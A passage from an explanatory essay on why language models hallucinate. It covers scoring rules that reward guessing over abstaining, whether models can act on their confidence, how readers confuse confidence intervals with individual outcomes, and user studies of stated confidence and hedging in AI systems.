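With s = 20% and δ = 0, the lower bound is only 7.7% for a million statements and rises to 18.0% for 100 million. For 10,000 statements, it is negative and therefore uninformative. The paper's simplified claim that a model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays is therefore accurate only for very large samples. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated algorithm has an error of at most about 21.2% with a million statements and 20.1% with 100 million, so the singleton rate is close to the lowest error a calibrated model can achieve.

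Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives an earlier form of the result that doesn't include questions or "I don't know" answers. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the earlier bound becomes vacuous once the training sample is large compared with the number of plausible statements missing from it, and that avoiding this requires a further assumption. It also separates two easily confused claims, that a calibrated model must hallucinate sometimes and that it does so at a particular rate.

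### When more documents would not help

A model can also be wrong because it can't represent the distinction it needs. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from the two words before it. Suppose such a model should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Its input is "out of" in both cases, so it must assign the same probabilities to the next word. If the two sentences are equally common, it is wrong half the time, however many documents it was trained on.

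For questions with C possible answers, of which exactly one is right, Kalai and colleagues prove that

generation error ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × (lowest classification error in the family of models).

With two answers and a lowest classification error of one half, this again gives one half. A model that can take in more of the sentence would fix the problem. The case resembles the middle-sized birds, but it could equally count as a missing feature, because the calculation left out the word "she".

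"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives letter counting as a modern example. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word in chunks, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D. The two models presumably had similar training documents, so a lack of examples probably doesn't explain DeepSeek-V3's error.

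Invented references to books and articles are harder to explain. People usually mention a publication many times, on web pages, in reference lists and in announcements, so its title should rarely be a singleton, a fact that appears only once in the training documents. Yet language models are notorious for inventing references. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. That is plausible, but it means that the singleton rate can't explain all false facts, and that a false answer doesn't by itself reveal whether the training documents or the model caused it.

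Web search supplies facts that the training documents lacked. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test with 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. On the research questions, search cut the share of nonexistent references from 38.6% to 7%. The share of claims that the cited source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, so a model can find the right document and still misreport it.

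### Why tests reward a guess

After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it more useful and truthful. They could teach it to say "I don't know" about obscure birthdays, but it would then score lower on most tests. A typical test awards one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so even an unlikely guess scores higher than abstaining.

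Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests. Nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer containing a hallucination. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but got over three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

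They propose to take away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to state this rule in the question. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering is worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points on average. This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, which is Chow's rule expressed in points. The table gives the average score for answering at different levels of confidence. Abstaining always scores 0.

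| Threshold t | Points lost for an error | 10% confident | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.60 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3, and the *Nature* version uses 3.)

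Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that some school and university entrance exams have used. Kalai and colleagues add that the model should know the scoring rule in advance, as students do. They tested this on SimpleQA with a safeguard in which the model answers twice, judges whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | With the safeguard | Score, penalty of 1 stated | With the safeguard |
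|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors for every model, but a developer would reject it if they looked only at accuracy and adopt it if errors carried a one-point penalty. It also raised all four scores when the researchers applied the penalty without telling the models, so stating the penalty isn't essential. But stating it lets one model do well under several penalties, by guessing when errors carry no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high.

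Kate Soule, who works on IBM's language models, objects in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* that a model which answers "I don't know" to everything is not very useful either. Under the proposed rule, such a model would score zero, and any model that could reliably identify its correct answers would score higher. With penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models in the experiment scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that never answered would have beaten them. This shows how overconfident they were, but it also means that a developer could raise a model's score by making it answer too rarely.

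Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold in their questions, so a model that follows stated rules might still guess too much in ordinary use. The three categories of right, wrong and abstain also don't cover partial answers such as "probably in autumn", which would have been a helpful answer about Kalai's birthday if the model could have narrowed the date to a season.

### Whether tests have changed

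A few evaluations now penalise errors. The *Nature* version mentions a "net score" that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. It gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so answering raises the expected score when confidence is above 50%. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) evaluates systems that look up documents before answering, and deducts 4 points for an error, which raises the threshold to 4/5, or 80%. The systems aren't told about the penalty, so the test measures how they behave as sold.

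The most prominent tests seem not to reward abstention. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examines four dominant benchmarks and finds that none does. Two of them are multiple-choice tests, where even a blind guess has a positive expected score. The paper adds that developers also use such scoring in training. When they train a model on school mathematics problems and reward only a matching number, the model is never rewarded for declining, and it may carry the habit of always answering over to questions it should decline.

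According to *Designing for Doubt* (2026), tests of agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer) have the same flaw. In one database task, the score depends only on the final state of the table, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets the same score as one that checked it first. In another test, an agent that takes extra steps to check may use up its allowance and score nothing.

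### Whether a model can tell which facts are rare

Penalties help only if the model has some indication of when it is likely to be wrong. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that a language model has "no mechanism for detecting absence of grounding", that hallucination comes from the architecture, and that abstention is just another pattern of words the model has learned to produce.

The safeguard experiment is evidence against this. Comparing two answers can reduce errors only if the answers tend to differ when the model is wrong. If the model never saw a person's birthday in training and guesses at random, two guesses will match only about once in 365 tries. Checking for disagreement between a model's own answers works much like checking for disagreement in an ensemble, and both miss falsehoods that the model has learned firmly. A system that finds such disagreement could tell the user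 "Repeated attempts gave different dates, so please check a birth record", which is more helpful than a guess or a bare refusal.

There is little evidence from 2026 on how closely a model's confidence follows the number of times a fact is mentioned in its training data. *I-CALM* (2026) compared the most popular third of a set of facts with the least popular third, using two small OpenAI models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini. Both made more errors on the rare facts, and their confidence was also less well calibrated there, where users most need it to be reliable. When prompts rewarded abstention, the share of wrong answers among the questions GPT-5 mini answered fell by about 11 percentage points for popular facts and 12 for rare ones. For GPT-4o mini, it fell by 5 and 8 points.

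Popularity is only a proxy for the number of training mentions. *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) grouped tokens (words or parts of words) by frequency instead, and found that one model's average confidence rose from 68% for the rarest group to 88% for the most common. But "the" is easier to predict than a rare word for reasons unrelated to knowing facts. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) tested facts about how things are related and found that larger models were better calibrated in most model families, but the basic confidence scores included too few low values to check calibration over the whole range. Confidence seems to carry some information about rarity, but none of these studies showed that it falls as the number of mentions falls.

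A model must also act on its confidence, and small models seem bad at this. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. With a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention but instead lowered it by less than one percentage point, which shows that the models were responding to the added wording rather than the threshold.

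Moon then told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so they didn't have to estimate this themselves. A model told that its answer had a 70% chance of being correct, for example, should give the answer when the threshold is 0.5 but not when it is 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the average score was 0.04.

Larger models do better, though still not well. The four in the SimpleQA experiment abstained more as the threshold rose. According to Moon, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that confidence predicted when models abstained and, in one model, caused them to abstain. But GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when its instructions set a threshold of only 10%, far more than it should have if its confidence was accurate.

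A developer can instead apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model how likely its answer was to be correct, recalibrated that probability on labelled questions, and kept the answer only if the result exceeded a threshold t, so raising t can't produce more answers. When the labelled questions came from the same collection as the test questions, this method did better at a threshold of 0.5 than the instruction to say "I abstain". But when Moon recalibrated on general trivia and tested on PopQA, a collection sampled evenly from popular to obscure subjects, the method did worse than that instruction at a threshold of 0.75. Recalibrating on one kind of question may therefore fail on another, and a developer who wants trustworthy confidence about obscure people probably needs labelled questions about them.

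## How experts misread certainty about an average as certainty about a person

People can misread an interval even when its numbers are correct. A common mistake is to treat precise knowledge of an average as precise knowledge of what will happen to one person. Zhang, Heck and colleagues (2023), in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, found this mistake even among medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty.

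Inferential uncertainty is uncertainty about an average, and outcome variability is the spread of individual results around that average. A larger sample reduces inferential uncertainty but not outcome variability, much as more training examples reduce a classifier's learning error but not its irreducible error.

### Standard error and standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far individuals typically lie from their average. The standard error measures how far the average of a sample typically lies from the true average. If σ is the standard deviation and n the number of people in the sample,

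standard error = σ/√n.

Suppose patients' scores on a recovery test have a standard deviation of 10. The standard error of their average is 1 with 100 patients and 0.1 with 10,000, but individual scores still have a standard deviation of 10.

Charts usually show uncertainty as an error bar, a line that extends above and below the average. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, and about 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true average. A 95% prediction interval extends 1.96 standard deviations in each direction and covers about 95% of individuals if their scores follow a bell curve.

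Now suppose that untreated patients score 50 on average and treated patients score 52, with the same standard deviation of 10 in both groups.

| | 100 patients per group | 10,000 patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval, untreated | 48.0 to 52.0 | 49.8 to 50.2 |
| Confidence interval, treated | 50.0 to 54.0 | 51.8 to 52.2 |
| Prediction interval, untreated | 30.4 to 69.6 | 30.4 to 69.6 |
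| Prediction interval, treated | 32.4 to 71.6 | 32.4 to 71.6 |
| Chance that a treated patient outscores an untreated one | 56% | 56% |

If we pick one treated and one untreated patient at random, the treated patient has the higher score only 56% of the time. That chance is Φ(d/√2), where d is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation (here 0.2), and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. It does not depend on the sample size. But with 10,000 patients per group, a chart of the confidence intervals needs an axis only from about 49 to 53, and the two groups look completely separate, so a reader could easily conclude that treated patients almost always do better than untreated ones.

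The 56% is also not the share of patients the treatment helps. An average gain of 2 points could mean that every patient gains 2 points, or that 60% gain 10 points and 40% lose 10. We can't tell which is true from the two averages, however precisely we know them.

### A game with sliding boulders

Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, had already measured the mistake among laypeople. Their 2,351 online participants imagined competing against an equally skilled opponent to slide a boulder farther across ice, for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars". They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, versus the standard boulder's 100. The distances had a standard deviation of 15.3 metres for both boulders, so the special boulder would win 57% of the time.

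Every participant saw a chart of the same data, 1,000 slides of each boulder, but was randomly assigned to see bars showing either confidence intervals or prediction intervals. Participants then gave the most they would pay for the special boulder and estimated how often they would win with it. The table shows the average answers when the caption explained only the type of interval in the chart.

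| Chart | Estimated chance of winning | Willing to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals | 86% | 80 |
| Prediction intervals | 67% | 50 |
| Correct answer | 57% | 17.5 |

The correct price is the one for someone who cares only about the average payoff, which the special boulder raises from 125 to 142.5 Ice Dollars. People may have had other reasons to pay more, but those would apply equally to both charts.

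These averages cover only the 1,743 people who correctly said that two standard boulders would each win half the time. Including the others gave similar results.

Adding the missing interval to the caption helped only partly. Participants who saw confidence intervals in the chart and read about both kinds of interval in the caption were still willing to pay 72 Ice Dollars, compared with 54 for those who saw prediction intervals with the same caption.

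In principle, a reader can convert a confidence interval into a prediction interval by multiplying its length by √n. In this game, the confidence interval extends about 0.95 metres each way, and 0.95 × √1,000 is about 30 metres, the reach of the prediction interval. Few people do this in their heads, and no one can if the chart omits the sample size. Readers may not know which interval the chart shows, either. Hofman and colleagues cite a review of articles published in *Nature Methods* in 2012, in which 49% of error bars showed standard errors, 42% showed standard deviations and 5% came with no explanation.

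### Which charts reduced the error

In a second experiment, Hofman and colleagues compared four charts, again with 2,400 recruits. One of the two new charts kept the confidence intervals but stretched the axis to 70 to 130 metres, as in the chart with prediction intervals. The other was an animation that showed one random slide of each boulder 2.5 times a second, so viewers could see how often the special boulder won.

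Participants were willing to pay 88 Ice Dollars after seeing ordinary confidence intervals, 70 with the stretched axis, 52 with prediction intervals and 49 with the animation. The stretched axis had much less effect on their estimates of the chance of winning, which stayed well above the estimates from prediction intervals and the animation. Stretching the axis to leave room for the spread is therefore a poor substitute for showing the spread.

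Some participants saw data for a better boulder, which averaged 116 metres and would win 76% of the time. Those who saw prediction intervals or the animation estimated this chance about right. Among those who saw confidence intervals, the average estimate was only 3 percentage points higher than for the weaker boulder, although the true chance was 19 points higher. Many people had put even the weaker boulder's chance close to 100%, which left little room for a higher answer.

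To find out what readers had misunderstood, the researchers asked them to show where 100 slides would land by placing 100 balls in 20 bins. As a group, participants placed the averages accurately whichever chart they had seen. For the weaker boulder, the true standard deviation was 15.3 metres. The standard deviation of the balls averaged about 11 metres among participants who had seen confidence intervals and 17.5 among those who had seen one of the other two charts. A standard deviation of 11 would raise the chance of winning only to 60%, so that average probably includes some participants who thought the slides barely varied.

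### Testing experts

Hofman and colleagues suspected that scientists would make the same mistake, and admitted that one of their own results looked larger to them when they drew it with standard errors. In one earlier study they cite, researchers in psychology, neuroscience and medicine had to position error bars on a chart, and most did not understand how overlap between the bars relates to statistical significance. In another, researchers and graduate students accepted, on average, more than half of a list of false statements about confidence intervals.

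Hofman and Goldstein then joined Zhang, Heck, Meyer and Chabris for three preregistered, randomised experiments with experts. Participants saw the same findings in charts showing inferential uncertainty, outcome variability, or both, and judged how large and important the findings were. Zhang and colleagues report that charts with only inferential uncertainty, the usual kind, can lead even highly trained readers to significantly overestimate treatment effects. The 86% from the boulder game came from laypeople judging an imaginary competition, so it can't be used to estimate the size of an expert's error.

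Because the findings were the same and readers were assigned charts at random, the chart must have caused the difference. Lack of training can't be the only cause, since these readers were trained in statistics and still did better with another chart. Better statistics courses are therefore not the obvious remedy.

Charts that showed both kinds of uncertainty gave experts a more accurate picture of the results, while their other impressions of the findings stayed the same on average. Researchers therefore have less reason to fear that wide bars will make a sound result look worthless. Layout is still a problem, as Hofman and colleagues had pointed out. An axis long enough for the prediction intervals makes small differences between averages hard to see, and two charts for every result take up space.

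### What readers imagine behind an average

Hofman and colleagues also worried that hiding the spread could feed stereotypes, because readers might conclude from a difference in averages that everyone in one group does better than everyone in another. *Dispersion vs Disparity* (2022) tested a related idea with charts of social outcomes for different groups. People who saw only a dot for each group's average agreed more strongly with explanations that blamed the group's members for its results than did people who also saw prediction intervals. The paper suggests that the effect depends on how wide the range looks. If so, confidence intervals might not help much, because they are short.

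Wilmer and Kerns (2025), in *The Uniformity Fallacy*, tested more directly what readers imagine when they see an average. They showed 134 people four bar charts of averages from psychology textbooks and asked them to draw 20 dots for each bar, one for each value behind the average. In 27% of the drawings, most or all of the dots lay inside the bar, as if the average were the maximum. In 35%, the dots were spread evenly over their range or bunched towards its ends, instead of thinning out towards the extremes. About half of the drawings had at least one of these errors.

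Previous statistics courses made little difference to how realistic the shape was (a correlation of 0.11). People who were more confident about where they had put their dots tended to draw less realistic shapes. Wilmer and Kerns's study suggests that many readers will misjudge the spread if a chart leaves it out, but it doesn't replicate the expert experiments because it didn't compare standard errors with standard deviations.

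### A narrow interval around 50%

People can make the same mistake when they read the output of a classifier that predicts recovery. Suppose it outputs "50% of such patients recover (95% interval: 49% to 51%)" for a new patient. The interval is narrow because the training sample contains 10,000 similar patients. It shows how precisely the recovery rate is estimated, but not which of these patients will recover.

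The table compares this patient with two others. The last column assumes that the frequencies in the records are the true ones.

| Similar patients in the records | Recovered | Interval for the frequency | Error rate when naming the more common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 40% to 60% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 49% to 51% | 50% |
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% | 10% |

The third patient's outcome is by far the easiest to predict, but someone who took a narrow interval as a sign of a reliable prediction would trust the second row most and the third about as little as the first. A wide interval can be a sign that the records contain too few similar patients, but the interval's width doesn't show whether a feature is missing.

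A prediction interval doesn't solve the problem here, because there are only two possible outcomes. When the probability of recovery is 50%, any set of outcomes that is right 95% of the time has to include both recovery and non-recovery. The probability already expresses the uncertainty about the individual patient, so the wording around it has to make that clear. The system could report, "Of 10,000 similar patients, about half recovered. The records don't show which half this patient resembles."

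Overall accuracy figures have the same weakness. Testing the Dutch register model on more than a million people established its 55% precision to within roughly a quarter of a percentage point, but did not increase the reliability of any single prediction that a person would have a child.

Wording alone can mislead in medicine. *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results* warns that readers may take "a 97% probability that the drug is more effective than placebo on average" to mean that the drug has a 97% chance of helping a particular patient. In the recovery example, a trial with about 177 patients per group that found a difference of 2 points would justify such a statement, if all effect sizes had seemed equally plausible beforehand. Yet a treated patient would outscore an untreated one only 56% of the time. The paper sensibly recommends stressing the words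 "on average", but it did not test whether that prevents the confusion. The extra captions in the boulder game suggest that it may not be enough.

### From scientific charts to classifiers

The experiments apply most directly to systems that predict a quantity. If a hospital system gives an average stay of 6.1 to 6.3 days for patients like this one, while individual stays range from 1 to 20 days, its user faces almost the same task as a reader of a chart with confidence intervals. It would be safer to show the range of individual stays as well.

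This mistake may be less common with a classifier, because a reader who sees "50%" can tell that the outcome is uncertain, whereas a chart of two averages with short error bars doesn't show how much individuals vary. The risk is probably greater when the interface replaces the probability with a label such as "high certainty", or shows an interval with no explanation of what it covers.

Who is deciding also matters. A health minister choosing a treatment for a million patients mainly needs to know whether the average gain is real, which the confidence interval shows. Hofman and colleagues deliberately asked questions that matter to an individual, who needs to know the spread. A developer who showed only the spread would make the opposite error, and the user couldn't tell the brown bird's 50% from the white bird's.

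The participants in these experiments judged treatments and groups from published results. They did not have to accept or reject a system's answer about a patient in front of them, and they did not learn over many cases whether such answers were right.

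## What users do with a stated confidence

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether people make better decisions when they can see a classifier's confidence. They asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in US census records earned more than $50,000 a year, the same question as in the income study described earlier.

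Participants saw eight features of each person, such as age, occupation and marital status, and how common high earnings were among people with the same value for each feature. After 20 practice cases, they worked through 40 more. Each time, they made their own prediction, saw some information from the classifier, and then chose between their own prediction and the classifier's. A right answer earned 5 cents, a wrong one cost 2 cents, and they learned the result straight away. Half of the participants also saw the classifier's confidence, which was well calibrated and worded as the number of times out of 10 that it was right about similar people.

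When the classifier's confidence was above 80%, participants who could see it chose the classifier's answer more often than those who could not, and when the confidence was below 60%, they seemed to choose that answer less often. Those who could not see the confidence relied on the classifier about equally at every level.

But the participants' final answers were not significantly more accurate. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the classifier was right 75% of the time. With only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right whenever a person and a classifier disagree, and it is more often the one with the higher accuracy on that kind of case. Keeping one's own answer therefore improves accuracy only where the person is more accurate than the classifier. In this experiment, the classifier was more accurate than the participants at every level of confidence, even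 the lowest. Low confidence correctly indicated that the classifier might be wrong, but the participants' own answers were still less accurate. When confidence was high, they mostly agreed with the classifier anyway.

In a second experiment, nine people saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction, but not the classifier's confidence. They relied on the classifier about equally whether its confidence was high or low. Both experiments were small, so they could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

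### Judging confidence from an explanation

Most language models don't display a probability with their answers, so readers have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States to make this judgment for 40 answers each. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers, but did not show participants this confidence.

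The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 50%. It was between 75% and 78% for the models' internal confidence, and about 60% for the confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right.

In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". This wording strongly affected how likely people thought the answer was to be right. Longer explanations also made people more confident, without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

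Steyvers and colleagues then selected the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. People's estimates for these responses were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This selection only simulates a system with matched wording, so nobody had the chance to learn from experience that the wording was reliable.

Participants who answered the multiple-choice questions themselves agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Like the participants in the income experiment, they mostly lacked the knowledge to correct the model.

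### "I'm not sure, but"

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could look for other information before answering. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half of the questions. For two of the groups, half of the system's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in a general form ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

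| | No hedges | "I'm not sure, but" | "It's not clear, but" | No AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 104 | 92 | 94 | 114 |
| Gave the same answer as the system | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Gave the right answer | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Said they searched the internet | 19% | 27% | 23% | 93% |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy. The effects of general hedges were weaker and not significant.

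Because the system was right half the time, the table also shows roughly which answers people stopped accepting. If a is the share of right answers that people accepted and w the share of wrong ones, agreement is (a + w)/2 and accuracy is (a + 1 − w)/2. With first-person hedges, w falls from about 67% to 52%, while a stays at 95% or more. These figures are approximate because the table's percentages are estimates from a statistical model, but Kim and colleagues also found that the gain in accuracy came from people accepting fewer wrong answers.

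The gain is surprising, because the researchers had added the hedges to right and wrong answers at random. Participants could not use a hedge to tell whether a particular answer was right. In the first-person group, people searched the internet more often after a hedged answer (34%) than after an unhedged one (23%), but their accuracy was about the same on both (76% and 74%). The hedges may have made them more careful with the system in general. Such caution is useful with a system that is wrong half the time, and the people without an AI system were the most accurate. The gain might not appear with a more accurate system.

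More detailed displays of uncertainty don't necessarily make people more careful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical questions with answers from a language model that was right half the time. Participants saw either a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, colours marking uncertain words, or no uncertainty information. Colouring the words made people agree with the model more often. The other two displays lowered people's confidence in their own answers without changing how often they agreed with the model. People who saw a score for each step also checked outside sources less, apparently relying on the scores instead. None of the displays reliably improved participants' accuracy.

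### Warnings in the right places

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studies warnings in a puzzle game. A person sees the target pattern and tells an AI system which of 24 pieces to place, but the system can't see the pattern. If the person asks for "the pink spiral piece" and two pieces fit, the system lacks a feature that the person could supply immediately.

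In their experiment, 210 people read recorded exchanges and decided whether to accept the system's moves, in most cases without seeing the board. Those who saw the system's original messages accepted 78% of the wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones. Another group saw messages that described the chosen piece precisely and expressed uncertainty only when the move was wrong. This group accepted 36% of the wrong moves and 74% of the right ones.

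The researchers could place these warnings perfectly because they knew which moves were wrong. A working system would have to rely on the model's own uncertainty, which had an AUC of only about 55% for detecting errors. When Poelitz and colleagues used that uncertainty to place the warnings, people followed the warnings but did not make better decisions.

The models' uncertainty in the game rose as instructions became vaguer, and so did their error rate, from 0% for the most detailed instructions to 77% for the vaguest. When the set contained pieces that were easy to confuse with the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but uncertainty barely changed. The three models tested, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, seldom asked for clarification. GPT-5 asked most often, on 16.7% of instructions. A question such as "The one with the thick line or the thin line?" would have been more useful than a hedge,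 because the person knew the answer.

### When the user can see the missing feature

A doctor who overrules a classifier's risk score may have noticed an important sign that isn't in the classifier's data, or may be guessing. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test to tell these two cases apart and applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel.

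Hospitals commonly assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine features, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. The doctors admitted 86% of the patients. About 42% of all patients had a bad outcome, meaning they needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or were readmitted after being sent home. If each admission counts as a prediction of a bad outcome, the doctors were right 55% of the time. Admitting only patients with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time, but it would have sent home 27% of the patients who had a bad outcome, compared with about 1% for the doctors. A more cautious rule, admitting everyone with a score above 1, would have been right 60% of the time, slightly more often than the doctors, and would have sent home only 2% of the patients who had a bad outcome.

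These figures might suggest that doctors add nothing to the score. The test looks at this more closely:

1. Pair up patients who have the same values for all nine features.
2. Count the errors in the doctors' real decisions.
3. In each pair, swap the two decisions with a probability of one half, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times. If the real decisions nearly always have fewer errors than the swapped ones, the doctors were using relevant information that the nine features don't contain.

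A swap changes the number of errors only if the doctors admitted exactly one of the two patients and exactly one of them had a bad outcome. Of 1,000 pairs with identical features, 44 met both conditions, and in 42 of those the doctors had admitted the right patient. If the doctors had known nothing relevant beyond the nine features, the chance of getting at least 42 right would have been the same as the chance of getting at most two tails in 44 coin tosses, about one in 18 billion.

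Doctors can ask, for example, whether the patient takes blood thinners. These drugs can make bleeding worse, but the score ignores them and the patient's records may not mention them. The test doesn't show whether this information or something else made the difference. It also assumes that admission doesn't affect the outcome, although a patient sent home can't receive urgent hospital treatment. Counting readmissions as bad outcomes reduces this problem. The method is less suitable for images or long medical records, because few cases match on every feature.

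The result shows that a person can be less accurate than a classifier overall and still have information that would improve its predictions. The hospital would do better to combine the score with what the doctor knows than to rely only on whichever is more accurate.

When a classifier has too few examples of a rare blood disorder, a doctor who has never seen a patient with it may not be able to help either. It is more useful to find a specialist who has treated such patients, or to collect more cases before relying on the classifier.

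### Telling users the cause

Researchers have rarely told people why a classifier's confidence was low and then measured what they did next. The case for messages like NIST's reply about the blurry bird therefore rests more on reasoning than on evidence about users.

In the income experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a classifier trained without marital status for half of the participants. They told these participants that the classifier lacked this feature and marked it in the table as extra information. This did not significantly change how often people relied on the classifier. But leaving out marital status had lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 84% to 83%, presumably because the other features contained much of the same information, so participants had little reason to trust it less. The result doesn't show how people would react if a more important feature were missing.

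*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of a system's uncertainty with explanations of its verdict and with no explanation. People's confidence in their decisions was almost identical in the three groups (5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale), and the groups reported relying on the system to a similar degree. However, the system's level of certainty affected people's confidence. This suggests that people noticed how certain the system was, but that explaining the uncertainty had little effect on their confidence.

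Clinicians say they want different information for the two causes of low confidence. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians about AI systems that prescribe drugs and pass uncertain cases to a person. In one scenario, the patient's condition was ambiguous and several treatments were reasonable. In another, the system had seen too few similar patients.

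| What the clinician would want to see | Ambiguous case | Too few similar patients |
|---|---|---|
| The competing options, with confidence scores | 71% | 37% |
| The patient's data, with no recommendation | 15% | 47% |

About 60% of the clinicians said the two scenarios needed fundamentally different approaches, and 23% would have treated both the same way. LaRocco and colleagues argue for showing no recommendation when examples are scarce, because doctors tend to defer to a system even when it is wrong. But fewer than half of the clinicians chose this option, and some wanted both kinds of information. Most of the clinicians worked in a single university hospital system, and they were stating preferences rather than treating patients. Nobody has shown that the display they prefer leads to better prescriptions.

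### Three messages for one patient

Suppose a classifier estimates a 20% risk that an emergency patient will need urgent treatment. The table compares three ways to tell the doctor.

| Message | What the doctor can do with it | Direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "20% risk" | Compare it with the risk at which the hospital admits patients | Several experiments, with mixed results |
| "20% risk, based on 8 similar patients" | Decide how much weight to give other evidence | None in the experiments above |
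| "20% risk, not counting blood thinners" | Ask the patient about blood thinners | One small experiment with a less important feature, which found no effect on reliance |

A percentage alone is enough if the doctor has to decide now and knows nothing else. How well people use a stated confidence depends partly on its form. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), people followed the model's confidence when it was shown as a calibrated frequency, such as a number of cases out of 100, but not when it was shown as a percentage. Even the frequencies did not stop them from switching to wrong answers. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) notes that less precise statements lose some information but are easier to process, and that lay people often prefer them. Results also differ between settings. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), confidence was not a strong predictor of whether people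 answering questions with AI help switched answers. In *Missing Pieces* (2024), a field study of gig drivers using an earnings estimator, different ways of presenting uncertainty had no uniform effect on trust and reliance.

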